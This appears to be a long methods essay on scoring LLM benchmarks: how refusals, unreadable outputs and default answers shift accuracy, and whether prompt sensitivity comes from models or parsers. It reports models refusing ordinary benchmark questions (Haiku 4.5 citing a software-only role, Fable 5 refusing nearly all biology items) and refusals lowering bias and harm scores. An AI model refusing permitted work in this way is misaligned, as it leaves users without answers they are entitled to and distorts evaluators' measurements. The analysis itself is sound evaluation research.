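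In some tests, the correct answer to certain items is "cannot be determined". *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a test of 142 questions on Australian clinical rules, included five vaccination questions on which the national guideline gives no instruction. The 28 models gave an instruction anyway in 82% of their answers to these questions. A scoring rule that rewards any definite answer would reward wrong answers to such items.

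The same response can even be scored as wrong in one test and right in another. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) asked four language models to sort scanned documents into 16 categories. In the main test, a label outside the list counted as an error. A second test used only documents that fit none of the categories, and the prompt offered "none of the above" as an answer. In that test, a label outside the list, such as "legal document", counted as a correct rejection of the listed categories. More than half of Mistral 7B's correct rejections were labels it had made up.

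Larson and Leach also set rules for other unclear responses in the second test. If a model revised its answer, they took the last valid label. If it hedged between two labels, they counted the response as unreadable. Responses that hit the token limit usually repeated one answer, which they accepted if it made up at least 90% of the repetitions. Epstein treated self-corrections differently, excluding two responses from Claude Sonnet 5.5 that gave an answer and then corrected it.

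Technical failures are the clearest case for leaving items out, but only if there are few of them. Epstein excluded individual requests that timed out, but dropped Qwen 3.8 27B from the comparison after 67 of its 284 responses were empty. A score based on the remaining 217 would have covered a different and possibly easier set of questions.

### How much credit does each rule give?

Most of the common rules differ only in how much credit they give for an unusable answer. If a model gives $R$ right answers, $W$ wrong answers and $U$ unusable ones, its score is

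$$\text{score} = \frac{R + cU}{R + W + U}$$

where $c$ is the average credit for each unusable answer. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions with four options each. Model A gets 700 right and 200 wrong, and 100 of its answers are unusable. Model B gets 740 right and 255 wrong, with 5 unusable.

| Rule | Credit ($c$) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 0 | 70.0% | 74.0% |
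| Pick an option at random | 0.25 on average | 72.5% | 74.1% |
| Drop the item | The model's accuracy on its usable answers | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Count as right | 1 | 80.0% | 74.5% |

Model B leads by four points if the evaluator counts unusable answers as wrong, but Model A leads by more than three points if the evaluator excludes them.

The last rule gives an upper bound on accuracy, though nobody would use it for a real score. If Model A had given a usable answer to every question, without changing its other answers, its accuracy would have been between 70% and 80%. Model B's would have been between 74.0% and 74.5%. Because B's range lies inside A's, we can't tell from these counts which model would have done better. A would have led if more than 45 of its 100 missing answers had been right, and trailed if fewer than 40 had been.

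Dropping the items amounts to assuming that about 78 of the 100 would have been right, the same rate as for A's other answers. That assumption is reasonable if a faulty server lost the responses at random, but much less reasonable if the model tends to decline difficult questions or run out of tokens on them.

### Counting as wrong or dropping

*JMed48k* (2026), a test based on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts every missing answer as wrong and gives the usual reasons for doing so. The rule makes every model's score cover the same number of questions, and it stops models from raising their accuracy by skipping hard ones. A candidate who leaves a question blank in a real exam also gets no marks for it.

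The rule makes the results of one of the test's experiments harder to interpret. When the researchers removed the figures from the questions, models in the GPT-5 family sometimes returned an empty answer and explained in Japanese that the figure was missing. Those responses counted as incorrect, so the scores reflect both how well a model can guess without the figure and how willing it is to guess.

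AusClinBench contains a real example of the reversal between Models A and B. Its answer form lets a model decline, and Kimi K2.6 did so far more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813:

| | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Accuracy, with declined questions counted as wrong | 61.8% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy on answered questions only | 72.4% | 69.9% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 23.5% | 29.9% |

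DeepSeek leads by 7.5 points under one rule and Kimi by 2.5 under the other. With about 137 scored questions per model, both gaps could be due to chance.

The bottom row may matter most to a clinic, which could not tell from either accuracy figure alone which model suits it. Epstein points out that software can pass a declined question to a person, but nobody knows to check a confident wrong answer. A clinic with staff to handle declined questions might prefer Kimi, while one that needs an answer every time might prefer DeepSeek.

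### Guessing at random

*MMLU-Pro* (2024) selects an option at random if its search patterns find no letter in a response. The stated purpose is to make sure every question gets an answer.

If each unusable answer is replaced with a random choice among ten options, the replacement is right a tenth of the time, so a model with 10% unusable answers gains about one percentage point. The gain is small, but this rule can hide a parsing failure. If the parser could not read any of a model's answers, the model would still score about 10%, and an evaluator might conclude that it was guessing. A score of zero would be a much clearer sign of a parsing failure.

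Nowak and colleagues describe another step in MMLU-Pro's scoring, which takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J in the response. As written, this pattern would match the "I" in "I can't answer that" and record the refusal as option I. Their own version falls back on the last sentence of the response and chooses at random only if the model gives no answer at all.

Random choices also make the score less repeatable. Guessing would usually get between 17 and 33 of Model A's 100 unusable answers right, so scoring the same responses twice could give 71.7% one time and 73.3% the next. An evaluator can avoid this by giving each unusable answer a quarter of a point. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) did so in an experiment that showed models the four options without the question. The paper argues that it would be unfair to penalize a model for an invalid answer to such a strange prompt.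 Counting the invalid answers as wrong did not change its conclusions.

### Choosing a default answer

Some scoring programs assign a fixed category to an unusable answer, or choose the option that most resembles it. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) examined the scoring code of eight published tests that combine text and images. They found that POPE counts an unreadable response as "yes". MMAD, a test about industrial parts, selects the option whose spelling is closest to the response, even if the two have almost nothing in common. When a model was asked whether a part was defective and replied "The object is a nail", MMAD's code matched the reply to "Yes" and marked it correct.

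The researchers saved the responses of five open models to 1,670 MMAD questions and scored them under both rules. Three models always gave a clear letter, so the rule made no difference to their scores. The other two often described the picture or answered in words:

| Model | No letter given | Closest option | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 29% | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37% | 74.1% | 52.2% |

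A few lines of scoring code alone cause a difference of more than 20 points. The difference is so large partly because MMAD's questions have only two options and the closest-option rule tends to favour "Yes", so the score depends on how often "Yes" is correct.

To find out which score was more accurate, people read 110 of the responses without a letter. The model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, but the closest-option rule marked 72% as correct. Counting them all as wrong was also inaccurate, because 17% gave the right answer in words, such as "No." If those rates hold for all of Pixtral's responses without a letter, the closest-option rule overstates its accuracy by about 16 points, and counting them as wrong understates it by about 5. A better parser could fix most of the smaller error without guessing.

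A default answer does little harm if almost every response is readable. On POPE, an easier test, the choice of rule changed scores by only about one point.

### Asking again

Repeating a request can recover an answer lost to a server fault, but it often fails when the model caused the problem. In *ScopeBench*, the test of cultural norms, 74 responses from Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were unreadable. The researchers sent each prompt once more, and none of the new responses was readable.

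Changing the request is more promising. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) tests models on factual questions in two passes. In the first, a model can reply "UNANSWERED". In the second, it is expected to answer, and any remaining non-answer counts as incorrect. An evaluator can then check whether the questions a model declined in the first pass are the ones it got wrong in the second.

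But the second request uses a different prompt template. Combining first answers from one model with second answers from another therefore compares the models under different conditions, even though they answered the same questions. The resulting score also reflects accuracy for a user who asks twice, which many users won't do.

### Using another model's answer

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with software that screened every prompt for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that a flagged prompt never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Programmers using the API got a refusal unless they chose to send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

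The testing company Vals AI published scores for Fable 5 under both arrangements on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

If both scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to 37.6% of the questions, or two fifths of all the correct answers in the higher score. Fable 5 must then have refused at least 37.6% of the questions and answered at most 62.4%. It answered 55.56% of the test correctly itself, so it was right on at least 89% of the questions it answered. That figure is little evidence of how well it knows biology, because Vals AI reports that it refused nearly all biology questions.

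The higher score reflects what a user gets from Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 together, and the lower one reflects what a user gets from Fable 5 alone with its filter in place. Neither measures what Fable 5 knows about science. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) page states that Opus 4.8 answered refused questions and lists the tests this mainly affected, but someone who saw only "Claude Fable 5: 93.18%" would not know that a second model had contributed.

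An overall average can hide the problem. On the Vals Index, which combines several tests, the two rules gave 75.14% and 74.92%, a difference of only 0.22 percentage points.

Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, also counted Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, but Opus 4.8 answered the 9% of questions that Fable 5 refused. Fable 5's own correct answers therefore made up between 44% and 53% of the test. Opus 4.8 scored below 46% when tested alone, so at the bottom of that range Fable 5 would have lost its lead if refusals had counted as wrong. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the refused questions as on the rest, it contributed about four points, and Fable 5 would still have led with about 49%.

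Some evaluators had trouble telling which model had answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the response. An evaluator who saved only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

### When not answering improves the score

Accuracy falls when a model stops answering, but a score that counts bad answers can improve. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2023 with BBQ, a test of social bias. Its bias score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means strongly stereotyped answers and 0 means no bias. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0, and the researchers thought they had made progress. Then one of BBQ's developers, who worked at the company, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out they weren't. A model that doesn't answer gives neither stereotyped answers nor the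 opposite, so it scores 0, but that score doesn't show how biased its answers would be.

Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5 on a ScopeBench task in which 21 models judged false statements about cultures. GPT-5.5 labelled each response appropriate, evasive or harmful. Haiku 4.5 declined about a fifth of the time, often explaining that it was designed for software work, and 25.4% of its responses were harmful, the lowest share of any model. The researchers left it out of the comparison because a model that refuses to judge a false statement has not recognized that the statement is false. Excluding only the evasive responses raises Haiku 4.5's harmful share to 31.7%, higher than the 29.0% of o3-mini, an OpenAI model.

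ScopeBench's accuracy figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. For the task with two categories, universal and specific, ScopeBench calculates accuracy as 100% minus the percentage of errors. An unreadable response stays in the total but does not count as an error, so it raises accuracy as much as a correct answer would. Haiku 4.5 gave 56 unreadable responses out of 3,323. Its published accuracy is 88.7%, but it would be 87.0% if those counted as wrong.

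### When the choice hardly matters

The share of unusable answers limits how much any of these rules can change a score. If 2% of a model's answers are unusable, giving them anything from no credit to full credit changes its accuracy by at most two percentage points. A model leads under any of these rules if it still leads when its own unusable answers get no credit and every other model's get full credit.

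In AusClinBench, Claude Fable 5 scored 82.2% after Epstein left out two responses that the parser could not read. Counting them as wrong lowers the score to 81.0%, still ahead of the next model's 79.6%. Declined questions did change the order of Kimi and DeepSeek, because there were many more of them than unreadable responses.

A larger share of unusable answers need not change the conclusions either. Larson and Leach gave each of their four models three prompts. One contained only the category names, one defined the categories to match the dataset, and one used general dictionary definitions. Mistral 7B gave an unreadable response to at least one of the three prompts on 2,771 of 38,377 documents, compared with 9 documents for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model.

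The researchers first counted these responses as errors, then repeated every comparison without the affected documents. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose by about three points with each prompt, but no comparison between prompts changed direction. For example, the model was 2.4 points more accurate with plain category names than with dataset-specific definitions before the documents were removed, and 2.9 points more accurate afterward. The failures affected all three prompts to a similar extent, so they had little effect on the differences between prompts.

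These comparisons were between prompts for the same model, not between models. Mistral 7B would still have ranked last of the four models with the plain category names, since it scored 57% and the next lowest scored 62%.

*Omni2Web* (2026), which tests how well models build websites from sound and video, found equally little effect. It scores unusable outputs as zero, and no model produced more than 41 of them in 918 tasks. Leaving them out changed no model's score by more than 2.21 points, and the same models led in all three parts of the test.

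### Reading the failures

Reading a sample of unusable answers often shows whether the model refused or the parser missed its answer, which a count alone does not show. Both problems affected Haiku 4.5's results on *ScopeBench*. GPT-5.5 had labelled 1,166 of Haiku 4.5's responses to the false statements with only the word "Evasive", but the parser expected a longer text and initially found no label. Correcting the parser recovered all 1,166 labels and showed how often Haiku 4.5 had refused.

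Another task asked for a letter from A to F, and the parser could not extract one from 598 of Haiku 4.5's responses. Looser search patterns recovered a letter from 112 of them. The other 486 were refusals that contained no letter.

An evaluator who suspects that responses were cut off can raise the token limit and run the test again. Hasan and Lwowski raised the limit from 16 to 64 tokens on MMAD. The share of responses without an answer letter fell only from 29% to 27% for Pixtral-12B and from 37% to 33% for Llama-3.2-11B, so the 16-token limit caused few of the missing letters.

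In norregel, an AI tool, Claude Code, read 30 unreadable responses from each of three models:

| Model | Unreadable responses | Refusals in the sample | Readable value in an unexpected format | Several values or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.0% | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.4% | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| NB-Llama 8B | 68.6% | 13 | 9 | 8 |

All 30 responses sampled from each of the two Claude models were refusals, but with samples this small, up to about a tenth of the remaining responses could have been unusable for another reason. The parser had missed some answers from NB-Llama 8B, a small Norwegian model. Nicolaysen extended the parser to accept three more formats, which recovered 113 answers and raised the model's accuracy from 8.5% to 11.5%. The same change recovered no answers from the Claude models.

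Once evaluators know that a model refused, they can decide whether refusals should count. Sonnet 4.6 was right on 40.2% of all the questions and Claude Opus 5.5 on 46.7%, but on the questions each model answered, they scored 45.9% and 46.9%. Most of the 6.5-point gap therefore comes from Sonnet 4.6's refusals. The two models may still differ in how well they know Norwegian law, because Sonnet 4.6 may have refused mainly the questions it would have got wrong.

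## Is prompt sensitivity a property of the model or of the scoring?

Prompt sensitivity comes from both the model and the scoring. Much of the reported variation in average accuracy comes from scoring methods that work with some templates and fail with others, or from prompts that never state the task. But models also change their answers to individual questions when the template changes, even when the answers are read by people instead of a parser.

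Suppose a model gets credit for the review "I love this movie" with one template but not with another. There are three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Response to template 1 | Response to template 2 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable model | "Positive" | "Negative" | The model changed its answer |
| Faulty scoring | "Positive" | "A rave review" | The parser missed a right answer |
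| Underspecified prompt | "Positive" | "I saw it with my sister" | The template did not ask for a category |

An underspecified prompt does not state the task or list the allowed answers. Underspecified prompts and scoring can overlap as explanations for prompt sensitivity, because a model that isn't given the allowed answers is more likely to use words the parser doesn't recognize.

### Replacing the scoring method

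In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that prompt sensitivity comes mostly from the scoring. They tested seven models, including Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six tests with 12 templates each. They compared older scoring methods with an LLM judge that is given the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the older method. The standard deviation across templates, a measure of how far scores typically are from their average, was 28 percentage points with that method and 0.5 percentage points with the judge.

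The ranking of the models also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under both templates.

| Test | Older scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
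| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The "same models" column gives the fair comparison, because the older method covered only the four small open models on the three multiple-choice tests at the top of the table. Adding three stronger commercial models makes the ranking look more stable, since a small model rarely scores higher than a much better one. On GPQA, the order of the four small models depended heavily on the template even with the judge.

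The paper also reports in its text that Gemma-2's accuracy under the judge varied by 0.17 on ARC-Challenge, but that is too large for a standard deviation of 0.005. If the highest and lowest of 12 scores are 0.17 apart, the standard deviation is at least 0.17/√24, or about 0.035, even when the other ten scores are halfway between them. The paper's detailed results support the figure of 0.005, giving Gemma-2 an average of 90.3% with a standard deviation of 0.46 percentage points under one judge and 0.48 under another. A range of 0.017 would fit these deviations, so 0.17 may be a misprint.

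### Two changes at once

On the multiple-choice tests, the older method scored answers by label probability, while the judge read generated text. The two methods therefore differ in both how they obtain an answer and how they read it. The comparison shows that label probabilities were unreliable with these templates, but not that a parser would have misread the generated responses.

The templates may explain why the probabilities failed. Five of the 12 require a set phrase such as "I have chosen option" before the choice, so the next token should not be a label. Four others label the options with numbers instead of letters. Hua and colleagues say only that the older method compares the likelihoods of the options. If it compared the letters A to D even when the prompt used numbers, that could explain accuracy near 25%.

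Gemma-2's scores fit this account. Scores between 0.25 and 0.90 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.325, so a deviation of 0.28 means most templates scored close to one end of the range or the other. This pattern looks more like a scoring method failing completely with certain templates than a model getting slightly worse with each rewording.

NarrativeQA and MATH are the only datasets on which both methods score generated text. NarrativeQA asks questions about stories, and the older method scores answers by the words they share with the reference, so "fifty years" gets only half credit if the reference is "50 years". Replacing this rule with the judge raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.87. On MATH, where the older method already recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, the judge made almost no difference. A careful parser can therefore be as stable as a judge, although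 neither dataset is a classification test.

The researchers also tested two older models to see whether recent training had solved the problem. With the judge, the deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Its average results were thus fairly stable even though the model was older.

### Stable averages, changing answers

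For each test, three students marked one model's responses to 50 questions under all 12 templates, 600 responses in total. They agreed almost perfectly with the judge on the multiple-choice tests, so the judge was not hiding differences there by accepting everything. Their readings also show how often correctness stayed the same across all 12 templates:

| Test | Model | Questions with the same result under every template |
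|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |

Hua and colleagues' conclusion that templates have little effect on correctness reasonably describes the averages, but on 24 of the 50 GPQA questions, Gemma-2 was right with some templates and wrong with others. Parsing errors cannot have caused this, because people read the responses. Random sampling is also unlikely to have caused it, since the model always picked the most probable token. The figures leave out cases where the model switched from one wrong option to another.

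Guessing could explain why many answers change between templates while the average score barely changes. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to half the questions and, for each template, guesses again among four options on the other half. Across 12 templates, its guesses on a question would be all correct or all incorrect only about 3% of the time, so correctness would vary on about 48% of all questions, the same share as in the GPQA sample. Yet the model's score on the full test of 198 questions would typically differ from its average by only about 2 percentage points.

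### Why two studies of MMLU disagree

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, make the case that models are unstable. They altered prompts with typos, extra spaces, rows of quotation marks, added personas and paraphrases, and tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models. For each model they recorded $Y_{ij}$, which is 1 if the answer to item $i$ with edit $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and split its variance into two parts:

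$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_i(\bar{Y}_i)}_{\text{items}} + \underbrace{\text{mean}_i\big[\text{Var}_j(Y_{ij})\big]}_{\text{prompts}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}_i$ is the average for item $i$ over all the edits. The items part is large if some questions are consistently easier than others, and the prompts part is large if the model answers the same question correctly under some edits and incorrectly under others. The prompts part made up roughly half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. On MMLU, it made up over half.

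In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reports a very different result for the same test. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four templates, and template choice accounted for 2.7% of the variance.

The two percentages measure different things, as a small invented example shows:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Accuracy |
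|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| Template 2 | right | wrong | right | wrong | 50% |

By the formula above, prompts account for half of the variance because items 2 and 3 changed, but accuracy did not change. Messing divides up the uncertainty in the average score, where changes in opposite directions largely cancel out.

The prompts also differed. All four of Messing's templates asked for a letter, and he required the task and answer format to stay the same. The default typo setting in *Brittlebench* gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, which produces more typos than most users would ever make. Romanou and colleagues describe their prompt share as an upper limit, because they ran each prompt once and could not separate the effect of the edit from random variation. The share also includes any variation that arose because the scoring missed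 correct answers after some edits but not others.

In their results, the loss in accuracy depends heavily on the kind of edit. The table gives the average loss, in percentage points, from the most harmful edit of each kind across six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typos and other word edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
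| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Because these are losses from the worst edit in each group, a typical edit would cause a smaller loss. Paraphrasing barely affected most of the models, which fits the stable averages in *Flaw or Artifact?*. GPT-5 is an exception, and better scoring may or may not explain why. Its losses show that a high score on the original prompts does not guarantee stability.

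Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measured changes in answers directly in four families of open models. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt versions that produced the most common answer. On three tests with fixed correct answers, this share averaged 94% for paraphrases, 87% for changes in layout and 83% when the labels changed, for example from letters to numbers. They translated the new labels back to the original options before comparing answers, so "1" instead of "A" did not count as a change.

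They report only 49% when the options changed order, but that figure is less certain. They say they tracked the correct option after each shuffle, but not whether they compared the chosen letters or the chosen options. If they compared letters, a model that always chose the same option would look inconsistent because the option's letter kept changing.

### Prompts that leave out the task

Messing also tried a fifth MMLU template that did not ask for a letter, but he excluded it because he required every template to ask for the same answer format. Many responses to it were cut off before they reached an answer. Including it and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%, which could have reversed the study's conclusion about MMLU.

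Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, argue that minimal prompts cause much of the sensitivity in earlier research. They compared ten minimal templates with ten that include instructions on each of three datasets: SST2 (sentences from film reviews), AG News and MMLU. The templates with instructions state the task and list the permitted labels. One minimal template for SST2 only adds "All in all, the film was" after the sentence. The researchers based both sets on earlier studies and had GPT-4o write more templates where they found too few.

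The researchers tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models, using both label-probability scoring and string matching. String matching searched up to 50 generated tokens for a label and rejected any response that contained no label or more than one.

With the minimal SST2 templates, the tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 84.8% when scored by label probabilities but only 14.2% when scored by string matching. The model usually gave the right label a higher probability than the wrong one, but it rarely wrote either. With instructions, it averaged 91.3% by string matching. The table shows these averages and several others, each followed by its standard deviation across templates.

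| Model | Dataset | Scoring | Minimal (%) | With instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | SST2 | String matching | 14.2 ± 15.4 | 91.3 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | MMLU | Label probabilities | 51.2 ± 20.7 | 68.9 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, tuned | AG News | String matching | 6.6 ± 10.1 | 67.4 ± 10.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | SST2 | Label probabilities | 82.6 ± 5.1 | 77.6 ± 11.9 |
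| Llama-2-13B, base | AG News | Label probabilities | 60.5 ± 7.6 | 49.4 ± 3.8 |
| Llama-2-13B, base | SST2 | String matching | 3.2 ± 3.4 | 0.2 ± 0.3 |

The large gain on SST2 could be evidence of either underspecified prompts or faulty scoring, because the prompt never mentioned the labels and the parser accepted only those labels. If a model continues "All in all, the film was" with "a delight", the answer is clearly positive, and an answer dictionary that included "delight" would match it.

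The MMLU result is better evidence against minimal prompts, since label-probability scoring involves no generated text to misread. But the templates also differ in how they end. All ten MMLU templates with instructions end with "Answer:", compared with two of the minimal ones. The other minimal templates end with phrases such as "Everything points to", after which a letter is an unlikely next word. The templates with instructions also resemble one another more closely, which would reduce the variation in their scores even if the instructions had no effect.

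The base models in the last three rows of the table did worse with instructions, possibly because they had not been trained to follow them. Even a tuned model could remain sensitive to the prompt. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 71.1% on SST2 with instructions and string matching, but with a deviation of 19.5 points. Adding the markers that chat models expect around each turn raised the average to 87.3% and reduced the deviation to 3.7 points.

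Solved examples helped more consistently with the minimal templates. Two examples per category raised the tuned Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on SST2, scored by label probabilities, from 84.8% to 95.1% and reduced the deviation from 4.0 points to 0.4. The effect of combining examples with instructions is harder to judge. On AG News, adding examples to the templates with instructions changed average label-probability accuracy by less than 0.2 points in all six models, which is so little that the examples may not have been included in those prompts.

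Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that other studies, including the one by Mizrahi and colleagues, also found large effects with prompts that gave full instructions. Missing instructions therefore cannot explain all of the sensitivity.

### What happens inside the model

With minimal prompts, the labels often had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001. Pecher and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that choosing between such small values is more or less random. The base Llama-3.2-3B scored 82.6% on SST2 although its two labels had average probabilities of only about 0.004. Accuracy did tend to rise with the labels' probabilities (the correlations were 0.76, 0.53 and 0.34 for the three models).

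The researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the correct category from the model's hidden states at each layer. Probes on the middle layers generally did well with both kinds of template. Probe accuracy peaked around layer 20 and then fell, often to about the level of guessing in the last layers. Llama-2 on MMLU was an exception, with probe accuracy close to guessing at every layer.

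The researchers conclude that the models can solve the task internally but fail when they produce the output. The probes support the claim that the information is present in the models. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so its success does not show that the model would have used the same information to answer.

Liu and Chu's finding that equivalent prompts move apart inside the model does not contradict this, because two hidden states can be far apart and still fall on the same side of the line that a probe draws between positive and negative. Liu and Chu also found that the template usually had more influence than the question on the raw scores the models gave to possible next tokens. We would expect this if templates differ in the kind of word that should come next, but also if template wording easily misleads the model.

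### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A crossed design, in which the evaluator combines every template with every parser, could measure the three effects separately:

1. Write several templates that state the task and list the allowed answers. Write a second version of each without this information but with the same layout and ending.
2. Collect a response to every item with every template, using the same model settings. Run some prompts more than once to see how much the answers vary when nothing changes.
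3. Save the responses and score the same text with several parsers. Record the label probabilities for the same prompts.
4. Have people record which category each response expresses, if any, without seeing the correct answer or the template.

Let $A_k(j)$ be the accuracy that parser $k$ gives for template $j$, and $H(j)$ the accuracy according to the human readings. The difference between two templates then splits into two parts:

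$$A_k(1) - A_k(2) = \underbrace{H(1) - H(2)}_{\text{change in the responses}} + \underbrace{\big[A_k(1) - H(1)\big] - \big[A_k(2) - H(2)\big]}_{\text{change in the parser's error}}$$

If parser accuracy is 79% with one template and 60% with another, but the human readings give 80% for both, the whole 19-point difference comes from the parser. The full and minimal versions of each template then help separate the other two explanations. The table shows invented results for each case, with human-read accuracy first and parser accuracy second:

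| Main cause | Full template 1 | Full template 2 | Minimal template 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty scoring | 80 / 79 | 80 / 60 | 80 / 35 |
| Underspecified prompt | 80 / 79 | 80 / 79 | 45 / 44 |
| Unstable model | 80 / 79 | 68 / 67 | 74 / 73 |

Real results would probably mix these patterns. Comparing average accuracy is also not enough, because a model could score 80% with every template while changing many of its answers. The evaluator should compare the human readings item by item and check whether a new template changes more answers than rerunning the old one does.

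The token limit needs to be high enough for responses to every template to reach an answer, since neither a person nor a parser can find an answer in a response that stops before giving one. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, raising the limit from 256 to 512 tokens increased Qwen3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 51.6% to 92.0%. At the lower limit, 59% of the responses were cut off.

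If one of the parsers is an LLM judge, its prompt has to stay the same too. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested judges that grade how well AI systems use software tools. Replacing a detailed scoring form with a one-sentence instruction lowered one judge's agreement with the reference labels by 4.8 to 6.5 points. Random variation between runs accounted for at most 0.6 points. The effect differed for another pairing of judge and model, so one check would not be enough to correct for it for every pairing.

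Two studies have already used parts of this design. *Inference for Reasoning Models* compared three extraction rules on one saved set of responses, so the differences it found can only come from the parser. *EuroLLM-22B* compared pattern matching and an LLM judge with human readings of 1,200 responses. Both studies kept the wording of the request fixed, so neither shows how parser errors change from one template to another.

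The human readings in *Flaw or Artifact?* come closest to isolating the effect of parsing, because they cover 12 templates. Students read 1,800 of Gemma-2's generated responses on the three multiple-choice tests. Scoring those responses with both a strict pattern and an answer dictionary would show how much of the difference between templates comes from parsing text, which the comparison with label probabilities could not show.

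## How can an evaluation measure and report these effects?

An evaluator can measure these effects by running every model on the same items with several templates, scoring the saved responses with more than one parser, and having people check a sample. Choosing the templates and parsers before seeing the scores helps, because changing them afterwards can unintentionally favour one model.

### The procedure

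1. Choose the templates before seeing any test results. Each should state the task and list the allowed answers, and all should ask for the same form of answer.
2. Set aside some items for development and collect responses to them from every model with every template. Write the parser from a shuffled mix of these responses, with the model names and correct labels hidden.
3. Freeze the parser by saving a numbered version and making no more changes. Decide how to score unusable answers.
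4. Run every model on the same test items with every template and save the full responses. Repeat some prompts to see how much the answers vary when nothing changes.
5. Score the saved responses with a strict parser, which accepts only the requested format, and a tolerant one, which also accepts other clear wordings.
6. Have people read a random sample of responses for each model and template, without seeing the correct labels or the parser's results.
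7. Report coverage and accuracy for each model and template, with both parsers and under every reasonable rule for unusable answers.
8. Publish the templates, the parser, the model settings and the raw responses.

For step 1, Messing adds that all templates should call for the same amount of reasoning and use the same scoring method. An evaluator can also test whether rewording has changed a question. Romanou and colleagues had a language model check 100 examples for every combination of test and edit. Three people also labelled 35 examples of each of the riskiest edits, such as typos and deleted words. The edited question kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

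The difference between the two parsers' scores in step 5 shows how much of a score depends on following the format. If a model scores 70% with the strict parser and 78% with the tolerant one, a company whose software needs an exact label should use the 70% figure. Someone who wants to know whether the model can recognize a positive review should use the 78%, after checking that the looser rules have not added false matches. The quickest way to check is to read the responses on which the two parsers disagree.

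If the readers in step 6 find a mistake in the frozen parser, the evaluator can correct it for every model and publish the scores from before and after the correction.

### How many responses should a person read?

A clean sample limits how often a parser can be wrong, but the limit is looser than many people expect. If the parser misreads a share $e$ of all responses, the probability of finding no errors in $n$ randomly chosen ones is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

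$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 100 responses, this is 3.0%. A similar calculation gives the limit when the readers find some errors:

| Responses read | Limit with no errors | Limit with two errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

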